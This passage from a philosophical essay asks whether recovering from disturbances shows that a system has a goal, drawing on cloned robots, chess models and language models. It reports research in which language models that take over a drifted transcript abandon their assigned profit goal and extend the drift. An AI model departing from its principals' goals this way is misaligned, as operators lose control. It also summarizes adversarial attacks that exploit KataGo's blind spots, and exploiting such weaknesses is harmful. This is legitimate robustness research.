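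Abandoning one goal can be evidence of a higher one, because goals form a hierarchy. In one of their examples, a guest at a party looks for ginger ale in the refrigerator and the pantry, tries a shop and finally gets some at a café. Giving up each of the first three searches makes sense as part of getting the drink. Similarly, the cat that leaves the mouse for the salmon may still be after food. But a robot that merely halts when it fails provides no evidence of a goal, because somebody may have programmed it to halt. Blind repetition, as when a faulty washing machine keeps running the same program, is evidence against a goal.

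This idea could become as permissive as Woodfield's proviso. If an observer chooses the larger goal only after seeing what the system does next, almost any change of activity can be made to look coherent. The observer therefore has to name the larger goal in advance. Suppose the observer predicts that a robot's larger goal is to recharge, then blocks its lane to one charger. If the robot turns to a second charger, its failure to return to the first supports the prediction.

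Barandiaran and Rama's main case study is a well-known mistake by infants aged about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant looks for it in A. The error becomes more likely with more rounds at A.

The robot arms tested by Zhou and colleagues made a similar mistake when they reached for an object's old position, and the researchers attributed the models' success on the standard layouts to memorization. Yet Barandiaran and Rama argue that the infant is trying to get the toy. In one experiment, infants on their way to the box at A changed course when somebody moved it. In another, infants looked toward other people more often just after searching in the wrong place, which Barandiaran and Rama take as a sign that the result had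 violated the infants' expectations. Experimenters also report informally that some infants go straight from A to B after failing, though there is little published evidence of this.

Infants also do better if they stand up for the trials at B instead of sitting. Standing up presumably doesn't give an infant a new goal. More likely, a habit of moving toward A, formed during the earlier trials, interferes with a goal the infant already has. If so, the infant's mistake is a real case of masking. A similar test for the robot arms would be to disrupt the memorized movement without changing the task, then see whether the arms go to the object.

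Barandiaran and Rama would not attribute a goal of its own to a robot even if it passed a recovery test. They hold that designers and users assign goals to machines, whereas a system has goals of its own only if it must maintain itself, as a living body or an interlocking set of habits does. By that standard, clone C, like A, lacks a goal of its own, and no recovery test can show otherwise. Applying their other requirements to clones means dropping the self-maintenance condition, which a critic may regard as the most important part of their theory.

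### The version of premise (2) that survives

All these cases are compatible with a narrower premise that adds the conditions premise (2) omits. Under that premise, if something displaces a system with goal G, the system will act to get back on course as long as it still has G, correctly registers its situation in time, knows of an available action that would help, can carry out that action, and has no stronger reason to do something else.

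The snake doesn't register the frog's jump in time, and the patient can't carry out the right movement. The chemist and Smith have no action that would bring them closer to their targets. The person at the door no longer has the goal. None of these cases contradicts the premise, because each fails to meet one of its conditions.

The narrower premise mentions the goal it concerns, so it can't define what it is to have a goal. Tugby's charges of circularity apply to definitions, and the premise can be used as a test without a definition. The premise also avoids the triviality of Woodfield's proviso if a tester can check each of the premise's conditions without looking at whether the system recovers. For example, a tester could steady the patient's arm and see whether the patient drinks.

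The tester can apply the same method to D by correcting its lane reading. D then drives to the charger from the side lane, so its earlier failure does not show that it lacked the goal. The correction must give D its location but not its action, because even A could reach the charger if the tester also supplied the action.

The narrower premise doesn't prove that A lacks the goal either, because nothing suggests that A registers its lane or knows what changing lanes would do. The reason to think A lacks the goal is that "drive forward" explains everything it does. D's route-finding produces the right action as soon as it has the right information, which is positive evidence that D has the goal. Whether that is enough depends on the theory of goals, but anyone who denies that D has a goal only because it failed to steer back would also have to deny that the patient with the glass has one.

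## Other reasons a trained model fails in unfamiliar states

Systems trained to win rather than to copy an expert can also fail in unfamiliar states. KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human, learns from games against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. Training adjusts the estimates to match the results of the games and the proposals to match the moves the search favored, so KataGo imitates its own search for winning moves.

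### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player, but it can query KataGo's network to predict the replies. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

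Their second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It beat KataGo even without the ban on early passing, and giving KataGo more search only partly protected it.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that at 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary itself loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

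In Adam Shimi's example, AlphaGo lost to a stronger program, so its losses were easy to reconcile with the goal of winning. KataGo's losses to an opponent that amateurs can beat are harder to reconcile with that goal, but its own estimates suggest that it misjudges the position. For most of a typical lost game, it put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Clone D similarly computes a route to the charger from a faulty reading of its lane.

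The effect of search supports the same explanation. Search selects moves by their estimated chance of winning and adds no new training examples. If KataGo lost because it had no tendency to pursue wins, looking further ahead should not reduce its losses. A skeptic could reply that only the search pursues a win, and that the network alone is a set of trained responses. But then whether KataGo has a goal would depend on whether the search is on, even though the network learned from the results of games either way.

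Training the adversary to find this weakness took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A random disturbance is unlikely to produce such a position. The result therefore shows that KataGo fails in some unfamiliar states, but it doesn't show that KataGo recovers poorly in general.

### What the defenses achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network, even though the network used only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network when the network used 4,096 steps.

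Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each one.

| Defense | KataGo-style program's search steps | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same training with more positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
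| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Protecting a program against any fixed attack took little computing power, and new attacks on a defended program usually took more than attacks on an undefended one. One adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. But none of the defenses stopped every new attack, and most of the successful attacks still used a ring. To a human player, these variants differ little and are about equally easy to defend against. Another adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 steps with a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit.

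Tseng and colleagues conclude that even after training on many examples, the programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs learn easily. They suspect that self-play is responsible, because an opponent with the same blind spots may never create the positions that would expose them.

A missing concept explains these losses better than a missing goal does. The system was trained to win, yet it learned to handle one disturbance and then failed at a slight variant, so this pattern is not unique to clones. The same failure in a clone is therefore weaker evidence that it learned the expert's responses without the expert's goal.

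### Inferring who made the mistake

A clone may also fail for a reason that does not apply to KataGo. Recordings often come from many people with different levels of skill. A model trained to predict the next action does better if it infers from the record so far what kind of person is acting. If h is the history, a is the next action and k is a type of demonstrator, the best prediction is

p(a | h) = Σ p(k | h) × p(a | h, k)

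where the sum runs over the types. The first factor is the probability that a person of type k produced the history, and the second is the probability that such a person would now do a.

Suppose the corridor recordings came in equal numbers from a careful driver and a careless one. The careful driver strays into a side lane in 1% of runs and always returns at once. The careless driver strays in 50% of runs and never returns. The careful driver accounts for 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.50), or about 2%, of the runs that enter a side lane. A clone that predicts perfectly will therefore steer back from a side lane about 2% of the time.

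If somebody pushes this clone into the side lane, it treats the push as a sign of a careless driver, even though carelessness didn't cause it, because the recordings contain no pushes. If the clone also received a label identifying the careful driver, it would return every time. It has learned the correction, so missing data does not explain its failure to return. The theorems on compounding error concern clones that make mistakes because they have not learned what to do, whereas this clone fails to return because it predicts that the driver won't.

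### A chess model after 20 random moves

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports evidence of such an inference. Karvonen trained a language model only to predict the next character in text transcripts of 16 million chess games that people had played online. Nobody gave the model the rules, yet 99.8% of its moves were legal.

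Karvonen then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. One probe correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of board squares. Another distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained model. The text contained the moves but not the ratings, so the trained model had apparently learned to estimate skill from the moves.

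The model played against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program. From the ordinary starting position it scored 69.6%, counting a draw as half a win. When each game began with 20 random moves, its score fell to 16.7%. Random moves resemble very weak play, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill.

To test whether the low estimate caused the poor play, Karvonen intervened on the model.

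1. Record the model's average internal activity during 2,000 games between strong players.
2. Do the same for 2,000 games between weak players.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a list of numbers called the skill vector.
4. Add a multiple of this vector to the model's internal activity while it plays.

| Model | Ordinary start | After 20 random moves | After 20 random moves, with skill vector |
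|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 69.6% | 16.7% | 43.2% |
| 8 layers | 49.6% | 15.7% | 31.3% |

The vector restored 26.5 of the 52.9 percentage points the larger model had lost, about half, and 46% of the smaller model's loss. Karvonen tried several strengths and locations for the intervention and reported the best results, so the exact fractions depend partly on that choice.

When games began from the ordinary starting position, the vector raised the larger model's score only from 69.6% to 72.3%, so it may not simply have made the model better at chess. Karvonen suggests that there was little room for improvement there, because the average game in the training data was stronger than the model's own best play. The small gain fits the idea that the random opening suppressed an ability the model already had.

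Random openings might also make the result of any game depend more on luck. A commenter in the online discussion *99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy* checked this with two settings of Stockfish. The stronger setting's win rate over 5,000 games was 81.2%, both with no random moves and with 20. Random openings don't seem to erase a difference in skill between two conventional programs.

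The post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* raises another possibility, that the model had learned only superficial patterns of play. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding the same vector at every move could hardly have given the model chess knowledge it lacked. But the vector restored only half of the lost performance, and superficial learning may explain some of the rest.

Another possible cause of the remaining loss is that the model loses track of the board. At 99.6% accuracy per square, a 64-square board has about 0.26 errors on average, so up to about a quarter of positions could contain an error. Karvonen measured that accuracy on ordinary games, and it may be lower after random moves. Researchers also disagree about how coherent such internal boards are. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites evidence that they influence a model's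 moves in the game Othello, but also a finding that an Othello model's internal board is fragmented.

A chess model that receives both players' ratings at the start of each game, such as Allie from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), could help separate these causes. If such a model still played badly after a random opening despite a high stated rating, faulty board tracking would become a more likely cause. The test would not be conclusive, because the model could give more weight to the moves than to the rating.

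### Winning a game and predicting its players

A player who wants to win looks for the move with the highest probability of winning from the current position. A model trained on game records instead learns the probability that the person in the record plays each move. The moves most likely to be played are usually similar to the moves most likely to win, because the people in the records were mostly trying to win and were often good at it. After 20 random moves, the two may differ, because a person who had played that opening would probably not find the best move.

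The model's weak play may therefore be a correct prediction. A recovery test that counts wins would record a failure even though the model was doing exactly what its training rewarded. Similarly, the clone in the two-driver corridor accurately predicts what happens in side lanes while it drives past the charger.

This doesn't establish that the chess model has prediction as its goal. Training rewarded accurate predictions, just as natural selection rewarded reproduction, but a system doesn't necessarily aim at what it was rewarded for. In the argument from failure, the expert wants to win. A clone could reproduce the expert's behavior perfectly in every recorded state by predicting it, without ever acquiring that goal.

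### Errors that follow earlier errors

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, spend much of their training predicting the next piece of text, so a record of poor work might affect them too. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. The model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

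Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate of 1% per turn would leave 86% of runs free of mistakes after 15 turns. The error rate also rose as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model correctly updated the previous total, so an inherited error did not count against it. Accuracy fell as the proportion of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

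The usual account of compounding error fits poorly here, because the next addition is no harder after a mistake. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models produce the most likely continuation of the text, and that a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them. They compare this to a drift toward a personality that makes errors. This is close to Karvonen's explanation, but Sinha and colleagues did not look inside the models for an estimate of skill. Earlier mistakes in the text might also interfere with the arithmetic in some other way.

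Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did not show the effect in this test. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Asking an ordinary model to work step by step or to check its earlier answers did not eliminate the effect.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Reinforcement learning may have made the reasoning models pursue success at the task, whereas ordinary models continue the text. Alternatively, the reasoning models may have been less exposed to the earlier mistakes, since the setup deleted their reasoning from previous turns and they worked on each turn afresh.

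Only the first explanation involves goals. The second has somewhat more direct support, because the reasoning models' written steps did not refer back to their earlier answers, and ordinary models also improved when they could see only the most recent turns. Both explanations could be true, but an experimenter would have to make reasoning models read their earlier mistakes before crediting them with a more stable goal.

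The effect may also occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks for AI agents and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. They caution that such judgments are subjective.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

A history can also show an agent pursuing the wrong goal competently enough. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied this in a simulated investment fund. The model's instructions told it to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to invest in stocks with low emissions. Goal drift is a departure from the assigned goal, which they measured at each step as

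drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profit stocks − money in low-emission stocks) / total budget

If the model puts 70% of the budget into profit stocks and 30% into low-emission stocks, the drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. Drift depends only on current holdings, so a model can bring it back to zero by selling the wrong stocks.

All the newer models kept drift at or near zero for 30 steps when they began with a clean history, but the older GPT-4o-mini did not. The researchers then gave the newer models a 30-step transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had each model manage the fund for the next 10 steps. They ran each trading experiment with 10 random setups.

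- Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift and increased it.
- The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out.
- GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal.

Reasoning therefore helped in this test but did not guarantee recovery. Unlike the arithmetic task, this test required the models to deal with the low-emission stocks that the previous agent had left in the portfolio.

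A missing goal doesn't explain some of the partial failures well. In another version, the instructions set low emissions as a temporary goal for 32 steps, then required a return to profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the first 42 steps, including 10 after the switch. Most of the models that took over invested new money in profit stocks, as instructed, but failed to sell the old low-emission stocks. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within 10 steps. The models that kept the old stocks may have been pursuing profit incompletely or interpreting the instruction narrowly.

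The wording of the instructions affected at least one model. GPT-5-mini consistently followed the profit goal perfectly after the takeover when the instructions explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held, but not when they left this requirement out. Its failure without the requirement looks more like uncertainty about the task than the absence of the goal.

Another possible explanation is that models which inherit drift give too little weight to their instructions. Menon and colleagues tested this by adding a user message that directly contradicted the assigned goal. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the assigned goal in every run, and Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often. But Qwen3-235B was also among the models that most readily adopted drift from the transcript, so a general tendency to favor the assigned goal did not prevent it from drifting.

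The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under that pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the same transcript might affect later models differently.

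### Could such a goal be the expert's?

Even if these explanations are correct, a failing clone may not have the expert's goal. A chess master who takes over a beginner's ruined game tries to win it, and has no reason to play worse because the earlier moves were bad. If a clone tries to win only when the earlier moves look competent, its goal is different from the master's, and is at most "win, if a strong player seems to be playing".

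This objection is stronger against the chess model than against clone D. D's mistake is about its lane, which anyone trying to reach the charger needs to know. The chess model estimates the skill of the player whose moves it is producing. A player trying to win may care how good the opponent is, but has no use for a guess about how badly someone like themselves would play next. The estimate still affects the chess model's moves, which is evidence that the model selects moves by some criterion other than winning.

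The narrower premise from the cases of snakes and patients, which excuses a system that misreads its situation or can't correct its course, supports the same conclusion. The skill vector restored part of the performance that the model lost after a random opening, so the model could have played better. Neither a lack of chess ability nor a badly tracked board can excuse that part of the loss.

Weak players also try to win, so if a random opening leads the model to imitate one, the model may lose skill but keep the goal. Win rates can't distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of the goal, but easy decisions, such as whether to take an unprotected queen, could help. A model that imitates a weak player should still take the queen most of the time, and more reliably than one that has stopped playing to win.

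The language models that took over the investment fund were given a goal in their instructions, so the objection in their case is that they abandoned it. That objection is weak against a model that puts all its new money into the right stocks. It is much harder to answer for Qwen3-235B, which kept to the profit goal from a clean start under the same pressure and favored that goal over a direct contrary request, but still increased the drift when it inherited another model's mistakes.

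## Cases of recovery without a goal

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after any push too weak to send it over the rim, and a pendulum slowed by friction comes to rest at the lowest point of its arc. If recovery is sufficient for having a goal, both have one. The marble is plastic because it reaches the bottom from any side, and persistent because it returns after a push. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem.

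Nagel refused to defend the recovery criterion by accepting that marbles have goals, because nearly every physical process would then count as goal-directed and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that a faulty device that persistently returns to the wrong state would have the wrong goal. For example, a thermostat stuck at 30 degrees would have the goal of overheating the house.

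*Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012) quotes Nagel's remark that people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed before Newton, and that better physics led them to reclassify such cases. Nagel left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis. If it depends on our ignorance of the mechanism, a cloned policy could stop counting as goal-directed once someone worked out what its weights do.

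### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel's solution was to require, in addition to plasticity and persistence, that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent. Within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. A mammal's blood stays at about 90% water because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. The laws of nature alone would allow the kidneys to work at any rate, whatever the state of the blood, and only the body's organization ties the two together. The marble's variables are not independent, because its position on the side of the bowl determines the force that pulls it back.

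Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries six versions of the condition and finds a problem with each.

| What the condition requires | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes if the temperature changes the band's length |
| At least two independent forces restore the state | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
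| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
| The restoring forces are independent of the deflecting ones | Most real goal-directed systems fail, because they keep the two in balance |
| The same, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about | The marble passes, because the balance depends on the bowl |
| The causal link between the two is not simple and direct | A pendulum passes if somebody adds enough machinery to it |

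Nagel proposed the fifth version in reply to a critic, and illustrated it with the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If someone disconnects the governor, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so the balance comes from how the parts fit together. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, which no longer returns if someone slices the sides off the bowl.

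Even if Nagel could answer this objection, his condition would not exclude clone B, which stores the rule "move to the middle". B steers right from the left lane because of its training, not because of a law of nature, and different weights would have made it steer left.

### Mayr's internal programs

Lee and McShea explain that the biologist Ernst Mayr called a process teleomatic if only natural laws govern it, as with the ball in the bowl, and teleonomic if an internal program directs it toward its goal.

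Nagel objected that having a program isn't enough to make a process goal-directed. According to Suppes, Nagel's counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex, which is controlled by a program but lacks the persistence of a goal-directed process. Nagel also thought it hard in general to tell teleomatic processes from teleonomic ones. Requiring both a program and persistence would exclude the marble and the reflex, but not clone B, which has both.

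### Surroundings that push a clone back

Suppose the corridor floor slopes down from each side toward the middle lane. Clone A, which outputs "forward" in every cell, rolls back to it after a push and reaches the charger. A record of its positions would show a recovery.

Tugby's definition of persistence requires the system itself to make the compensating changes. This excludes A, which does the same thing on a slope as on a level floor. An observer who counts the floor as part of the system gets a different answer, since the robot and floor together do return to the middle, much as the marble and bowl return to rest. Mayr's distinction also excludes this recovery if we apply it to the return and not to the robot, because gravity brings A back, although a program makes it drive forward.

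Robot arms are harder to exclude. If somebody shoves an arm that has a low-level position controller, the controller measures the error and corrects it, so the return involves both an internal program and parts that compensate for one another. But the controller would hold the arm over an empty table just as firmly as over a cup. The return may count as goal-directed under Nagel's and Mayr's conditions, but that doesn't show that the policy has the goal of picking up the cup.

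We can't solve the problem by discounting every recovery that relies on the surroundings. In earlier work that Lee and McShea summarize, McShea holds that something outside a goal-directed entity, which he calls the field, always helps to direct it. For a bacterium, the field is the chemical gradient around the food. For a person groping for a light switch in the dark, it is the shape of the wall. The person uses the wall to decide where to reach next, whereas the slope moves clone A without affecting its output.

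Bedau thinks the marble lacks a goal because its return is of no value to anything, not because the system is too simple. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance with an organ built like a marble in a bowl, and people who use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable. The marble moves exactly as before, but it is now part of a goal-directed system because its return benefits the animal or the people.

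If somebody slopes the corridor floor so that robots reach their chargers, A's return serves that person's goal. Whether A could have a goal of its own would depend on whether anything can be good or bad for A. Bedau thinks things can be good or bad for a plant but not for a vortex in a draining bathtub. On his account, then, no amount of successful recovery would show that a clone has its own goal. His account needs a theory of value, which he does not claim to provide.

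### How a table of corrections grows

A clone can also recover by using a stored correction, which is a learned response to a particular deviation, without computing what would reach the target. Clones can learn such responses from the examples that DAgger and noise injection provide. In the corridor, clone B needs only one rule, because a push can change only its lane.

The number of corrections a robot needs can grow exponentially with the number of ways it can be disturbed. Suppose there are k independent kinds of disturbance, such as changes in sideways position, heading, speed and load, and each can take m values. A table with a correction for every combination has m^k entries. If each disturbance can be corrected separately, the table needs only m × k entries.

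| Disturbances with ten values each | Entries for every combination | Entries if the corrections are separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 60 |

Separate corrections work for disturbances that don't affect each other, such as a change of lane and a dim headlight, but not for sideways position and heading. A robot to the left of its course should usually turn right, but if it is already pointing sharply right, turning further right could carry it across to the other side.

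A clone might store the right action for 1,000 of the million combinations and otherwise pick one of three actions at random. It would be right about 33% of the time on randomly chosen combinations, because the stored entries cover only 0.1% of cases. A clone that is right in 90 of 100 such tests isn't relying on this kind of table.

A policy that recovers from a combination of disturbances absent from its training data might still be relying on a lookup table. A table can return the entry closest to the current situation, and nearby situations often call for the same action. If there are six disturbances and the right action depends only on whether each is low, medium or high, there are 3^6 = 729 cases, and 1,000 well-chosen entries could cover them all. A combination can therefore be absent from the training data but require the same action as one that is present.

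### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argues that even a perfect record of behavior cannot rule out that a lookup table produced it. He rejects the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and describes a machine that has this capacity for an hour at a time.

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are sensible.
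2. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it.
3. The machine picks one of these at random and prints the next sentence.
4. After each new sentence, it repeats the search with the whole conversation so far.

The machine can answer anything sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. Jones appears to play brilliantly, but his games are no evidence of his own ability.

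Block extends the argument to robots. If senses have a limited resolution, a robot can receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a finite time, so programmers could in principle make a table that lists a suitable response to each. If they choose responses that take the robot to the charger, it will return from every displacement that allows a return, go around boxes, and follow the charger when somebody moves it. If Block's reasoning about intelligence also applies to goals, the goal behind this behavior belongs to the programmers, just as the chess skill belonged to the grandmasters.

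Clone B's rule is a small version of such a table. If B learned the rule from an expert's corrections, the expert steered back to reach the charger, and B reproduces the steering. But Block's argument doesn't apply to every machine that got its abilities from people. He accepts that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems could be intelligent, so he has no reason to dismiss clone C, which computes a route, just because somebody built or trained it.

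A follower of Dennett may deny that the table matters. Attributing the goal of reaching the charger to the robot predicts its behavior far more briefly than copying out the table does, and the intentional stance requires little else. On this view, the table robot has the goal, and recovery under sufficiently varied conditions may be all the evidence anyone needs. Block's example is persuasive to people who think that how a system produces its behavior can also matter.

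### What a compact policy must compute

No one could build the full conversation machine from ordinary matter. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences then has 10^1500 possible versions, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

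That reply also applies to the recovery criterion if the criterion is meant to define having a goal. It matters less to someone testing an actual clone, whose memory is limited. If a network with a billion weights handles far more kinds of disturbance than it could store separately, it must compute something general. Block considers adding a similar condition, based on Newell and Simon's view that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. He answers that anyone who adds it has conceded his point, since it concerns internal processing and not just behavior. An evaluator can concede this and still use the test, because the size of the network is usually known.

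A compact policy may compute a general rule that is very simple. For example, a rule that halves any steering error needs one number and applies to errors of every size. Like the retrained racing kart's weighted sum, this rule neither stores a list of cases nor calculates which actions would reach the target.

A clone that computes its responses instead of looking them up may also recover without having a goal. Block describes a computer that predicts a person's responses by calculating the paths of all the particles in the person's body. It would not need an exponentially growing table, because it would solve the same equations repeatedly. Block thinks it would only be mimicking the person, though he admits that this needs more discussion. A clone that contained a detailed simulation of the expert could return from disturbances that nobody had recorded, because the simulated expert would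 return. Whether that clone would share the expert's goal is as disputable as whether Block's computer would be intelligent.

### World models are not goals

A general policy might contain a world model, which predicts what each action will lead to. Cyberneticists have long linked control to models through a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, often summarized as saying that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible follows a deterministic policy. The theorem's interpreters call that policy a model. Even a policy that always outputs the same action would count, so by that standard clone A's "forward" could be a model of the corridor.

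Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that receive a goal as part of their input. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent can observe them fully and get from any state to any other. The probabilities of what follows each action stay constant, and the agent has at least two actions and a deterministic policy. A goal may require up to n subgoals in sequence, or be met by any one of several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

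If n is greater than 1, the agent's policy then determines an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501. So an agent that succeeds at long tasks nearly as often as possible must contain accurate information about the effects of its actions.

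The proof obtains this information by giving the agent choices. Suppose a robot's lane changes sometimes fail on a slippery floor, and an experimenter wants to know how often they succeed. The experimenter gives the robot a goal it can satisfy in two ways. It can beep and then have at most k of its next 20 lane changes succeed, or flash a light and then have more than k succeed. If the true probability of success is 0.7, an optimal robot flashes the light when k is 13 or less and beeps when k is 14 or more. The experimenter can infer from the switch at 14 out of 20 that the probability is close to 0.7, without watching any lane changes.

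The theorem doesn't apply to clone B, which takes no goal as input and has only ever headed for one place. It doesn't apply to the corridor either, because a robot that only drives forward cannot return to an earlier cell. Recovery toward a single target therefore doesn't imply a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for goals it must achieve in the next step without its policy containing any information about the probabilities. B's corrections each take one step, so they are at least similar to this case.

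*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For randomized agents, δ must be below one half. Another version of the theorem requires the agent to be good only at goals that offer two alternatives. This greatly reduces the number of goals required, though the number still grows exponentially with n.

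Expecting an agent to be equally competent everywhere is unrealistic. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that for any δ below 1, a suboptimal deterministic policy that uses only the current state and the goal will violate the bound on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, so a robot could pass for lane changes and fail for braking. In the best case, with δ = 0 and goals of depth 9, their estimate of a transition's probability is off by at most 0.05. Their algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it checks an agent against dynamics that the tester already knows.

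Richens and colleagues also trained an agent in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tested, the agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. They still recovered a model with a low average error. So the method can work on imperfect agents, at least in simple environments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

None of this gives the agent a goal of its own. In the theorem, whoever instructs the agent supplies the goal, and the same policy will drive to the charger on one instruction and keep away from it on the next. Richens and colleagues point out that their result proves the policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also compare their method with two familiar problems. Planning finds a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and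 a model, and their method finds a model from a policy and a goal. An observer who has seen only a clone's behavior has only the policy, and must assume either a model or a goal to infer the other.

### The goose and the wasp

Some animals correct their course skillfully but seem insensitive to whether they are achieving anything. Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen (1938) described how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of its nest. The goose puts its bill behind the egg and draws it back, with small sideways movements that keep the egg from slipping away. If someone removes the egg after the goose has started, the sideways movements stop, but the goose goes on drawing its bill back to the nest.

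The goose seems to combine a fixed pull with a correction that responds to the egg's position. Together they bring the egg back to the nest even if it rolls unevenly, so an experimenter who only nudged the egg would see good recovery. Removing the egg shows that the pull doesn't depend on having an egg to retrieve.

This is still weak evidence that the goose has no goal. A single pull is short, and the snake's strike showed that an animal may be unable to adjust a movement once it has begun. The goose could want the egg back and still use a movement that runs to completion. The experiment does show that an animal can make good corrections during a movement without the whole movement depending on its result.

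The better-known story is about a digger wasp, which drags a paralyzed cricket to the entrance of its burrow, goes inside to inspect the burrow, and comes back out to fetch the cricket. If someone moves the cricket a short distance away during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version, the wasp will repeat this forever, which is taken to show that it is a mindless machine. Each return to the entrance is a successful recovery, so the story would be a good example of recovery without a goal if it were true.

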